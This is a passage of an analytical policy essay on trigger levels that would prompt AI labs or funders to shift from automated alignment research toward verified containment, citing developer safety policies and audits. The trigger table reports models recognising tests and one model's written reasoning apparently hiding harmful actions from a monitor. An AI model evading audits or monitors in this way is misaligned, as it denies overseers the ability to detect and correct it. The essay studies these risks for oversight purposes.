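| Very loose | 95% | 60% | 1.5 |

Missing a failure is twice as bad for the funder as a false alarm, so the loose setting does slightly better than the stricter ones, even though it would give a false alarm for a quarter of successful research programmes. Timing matters more than strictness, because any of these signals two years after the start is more useful than a perfect signal after three years, which would come half a year too late to use.

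### Five candidate triggers

Each trigger in the table comes from a weakness that has already appeared in experiments or incidents. The proposed levels are judgements, and an organisation with different costs should choose different ones.

| Trigger | What it would show | Proposed level | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers miss planted flaws | Errors in AI-written safety research can reach the overall safety assessment | Qualified reviewers with good AI help miss more than half of the flaws in two successive tests | No published test on alignment research; reviewers with AI help missed about 90% in a biology paper |
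| Audits miss known model organisms | A clean audit is weak evidence, and auditors are not closing the gap | Six or more of 20 new flaws missed in two successive generations of models | No published series of this size; Anthropic's audits missed one of the four exercises it reported in April |
| Methods fail to transfer to larger models | Gains on small models do not protect the models in use | Most leading methods lose over half their benefit on production models in two successive generations | Mixed: one idea failed on Claude Sonnet 4, but later methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger |
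| Outside auditors reach no conclusion | Models recognise tests too well for a pass to mean much | Two independent auditors, given the time and access they asked for, reach no conclusion about the same model | One case, Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, with little time |
| Monitoring of reasoning degrades | A model's written reasoning hides misbehaviour instead of exposing it | Monitors catch fewer planted harmful actions with the reasoning than without it in two successive generations | Seen in one incident, where a monitor flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions with the reasoning and half without it |

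None of the five has clearly reached its proposed level. For the first two, this is not reassuring, because nobody appears to have published the tests they need. The organisation should commit to a date for each test result and treat a missing result as an alarm, because otherwise a laboratory could avoid setting off a trigger by not running the test.

The limit is six misses in 20 because an audit with 91% sensitivity, enough for the laboratory with a 1% risk limit, would miss six or more flaws less than 1% of the time, while an audit with 60% sensitivity would do so about 87% of the time. The level requires the same result in two generations because a bad audit is only one sign that automated alignment is failing, and the laboratory might still fix it.

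Several triggers together can make up for the weakness of each one. Suppose each of the five triggers independently catches 60% of failures and gives false alarms 10% of the time. If the funder shifts when any one fires, it catches 99% of failures but has false alarms 41% of the time, and the plan is worth 3.1. If it waits for two, it catches 91% with 8% false alarms, and the plan is worth 4.9. Waiting for three lowers the value to 4.0.

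These figures are too optimistic, because the five triggers are related. For example, a model that recognises when it is being tested could pass both the internal and the outside audit. Still, shifting when two of the five triggers fire seems a sensible starting rule. A single trigger could prompt a smaller response, such as having a different team repeat the test while another begins the specification for a containment system.

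The action also has to suit the failure. Verified containment is a reasonable response if audits or monitors stop working, but not if reviewers miss most planted flaws in safety research. If reviewers miss those flaws, the laboratory should stop using the research to justify releases, whether or not it shifts effort toward proofs.

### What developers have committed to

In March 2023 Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI safety might be. In the pessimistic scenario, it planned to gather evidence that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe and to warn others. It did not name a measured result that would show which scenario it was in.

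Later that year, Anthropic made a firmer promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development even if competitors did not. *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (The Indian Express) reports that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. The policy now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models cross certain thresholds, but Anthropic does not commit to following all of these recommendations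 on its own.

A strong argument is close to what safety engineers call a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can combine many kinds of evidence, including proofs. A safety case is a poor trigger for shifting effort unless someone has said what would make the argument too weak, because a company under pressure can nearly always produce another argument.

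The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in one case, when it has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then hold back development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This case may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

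Section 10.1 of Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview covers observations that could change the company's risk assessment, but it doesn't list any specific ones. Anthropic writes that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, and that it will probably repeat the analysis for new training runs that might change the result. Repeating the analysis is sensible, but it doesn't commit anyone to a different approach.

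The August risk report would be easier to turn into triggers, because Anthropic breaks its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. Anthropic argues in part that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment. The company could say in advance how many planted flaws its auditors would have to miss before it withdrew that claim, and what it would do next.

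OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. OpenAI expects to update the framework as its processes and the regulations change. Revisions are reasonable in a fast-moving field, but they make a framework less useful as a promise about what the company will do after a particular result.

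Anthropic made its most concrete change of course on 30 November 2026, when it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and began a 14-day wait before newly trained models can help to develop later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These actions are clear, and the January review has a date, but no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is "satisfied". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince it of this.

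Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have publicly said it would turn to guaranteed safe AI if testing failed. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends internal compartments, code review, monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave. It also plans ambitious security research, which could in principle include verified software. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. This is a substantial shift, but mostly towards more of the work Anthropic already does.

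### Who should judge

Companies mostly leave these decisions to their own staff and boards. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans 2025 Edition* reports that in 2025, internal councils at Google DeepMind approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold, and an internal advisory group at OpenAI reported to its leadership and a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers already impose.

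The threshold formula shows why this is a problem even if everyone is honest. A company pays most of the cost of a shift, but much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe goes to people outside it. If the company counts only half the value of a working fallback, its threshold rises from 33% to 67%. If it counts only a third, the threshold is 100% and it will never shift. Ammann wants the people affected by a system to help decide which risks are acceptable, and the same argument supports letting them help set the triggers.

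Anthropic agrees that outsiders should eventually judge whether its safety arguments are good enough. Its policy requires outside reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and the trust's approval. But it requires a review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The trust can also ask for a review at any time, which is an important safeguard if it uses this power.

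METR's investigation shows that an outside judge can see a developer's confidential evidence but may not be able to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Both concerns are understandable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

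A precise trigger would reduce this problem. An evaluator could announce that auditors had missed seven of 20 planted flaws without revealing how the company trains its models. The public would still have to trust the evaluator to choose fair flaws and count correctly, but would not have to trust its interpretation of a large body of secret evidence. In METR's investigation, much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

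Regulators could go further than a company's voluntary trigger by setting a legal requirement, which would also apply to the company's competitors. Business Today reports that Amodei wants governments to be able to stop the training or deployment of models that do not meet safety requirements.

### How thresholds drift

Competition can raise a company's threshold without anyone deciding to take more risk. In the running model, the threshold is 33% if a full shift costs 10. If a rival is about to release a better model and delay would double the cost of shifting, the threshold rises to 67%. If the cost would triple, the threshold reaches 100%. A laboratory that recalculates its threshold when the alarm comes may therefore conclude that the alarm no longer justifies acting.

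Anthropic's reason for rewriting its policy follows this pattern. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This may well be right, and Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. But when companies are competing, outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may revise if its rivals don't follow suit. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy depends on trust because the company can change it whenever it likes.

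Thresholds can also drift through small changes that each have a good explanation. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It also revised version 3 of the policy four times between February and July 2026. Not all these changes weakened the policy; one gave the trust more power over outside reviews. But anyone relying on the February text in July would have needed to check every revision.

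Measurement gets harder too. In February 2026, before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a good way to handle an unclear result, because the company takes the precaution without first having to establish that it is necessary.

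An organisation could make drift harder by letting a stricter trigger take effect immediately, but applying a looser one only after a year's notice and never to a model already in training. It should also record the figures for p, w, V and C used to set the original level, so that anyone proposing a new level has to say which figure has changed and why.

Promises to move researchers should be easier to keep under competition than promises to stop development. A company that moves 50 people to verified containment can continue to train and sell models, so it gives up much less to its rivals than it would by pausing. A philanthropic or government funder faces even less competitive pressure. It could set aside the money for a full shift now, let an independent evaluator judge the tests, and agree to release the money when two of the five triggers fire. The laboratory would still have to allow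 the tests, but it could not cancel the shift if the triggers fired at an inconvenient time.
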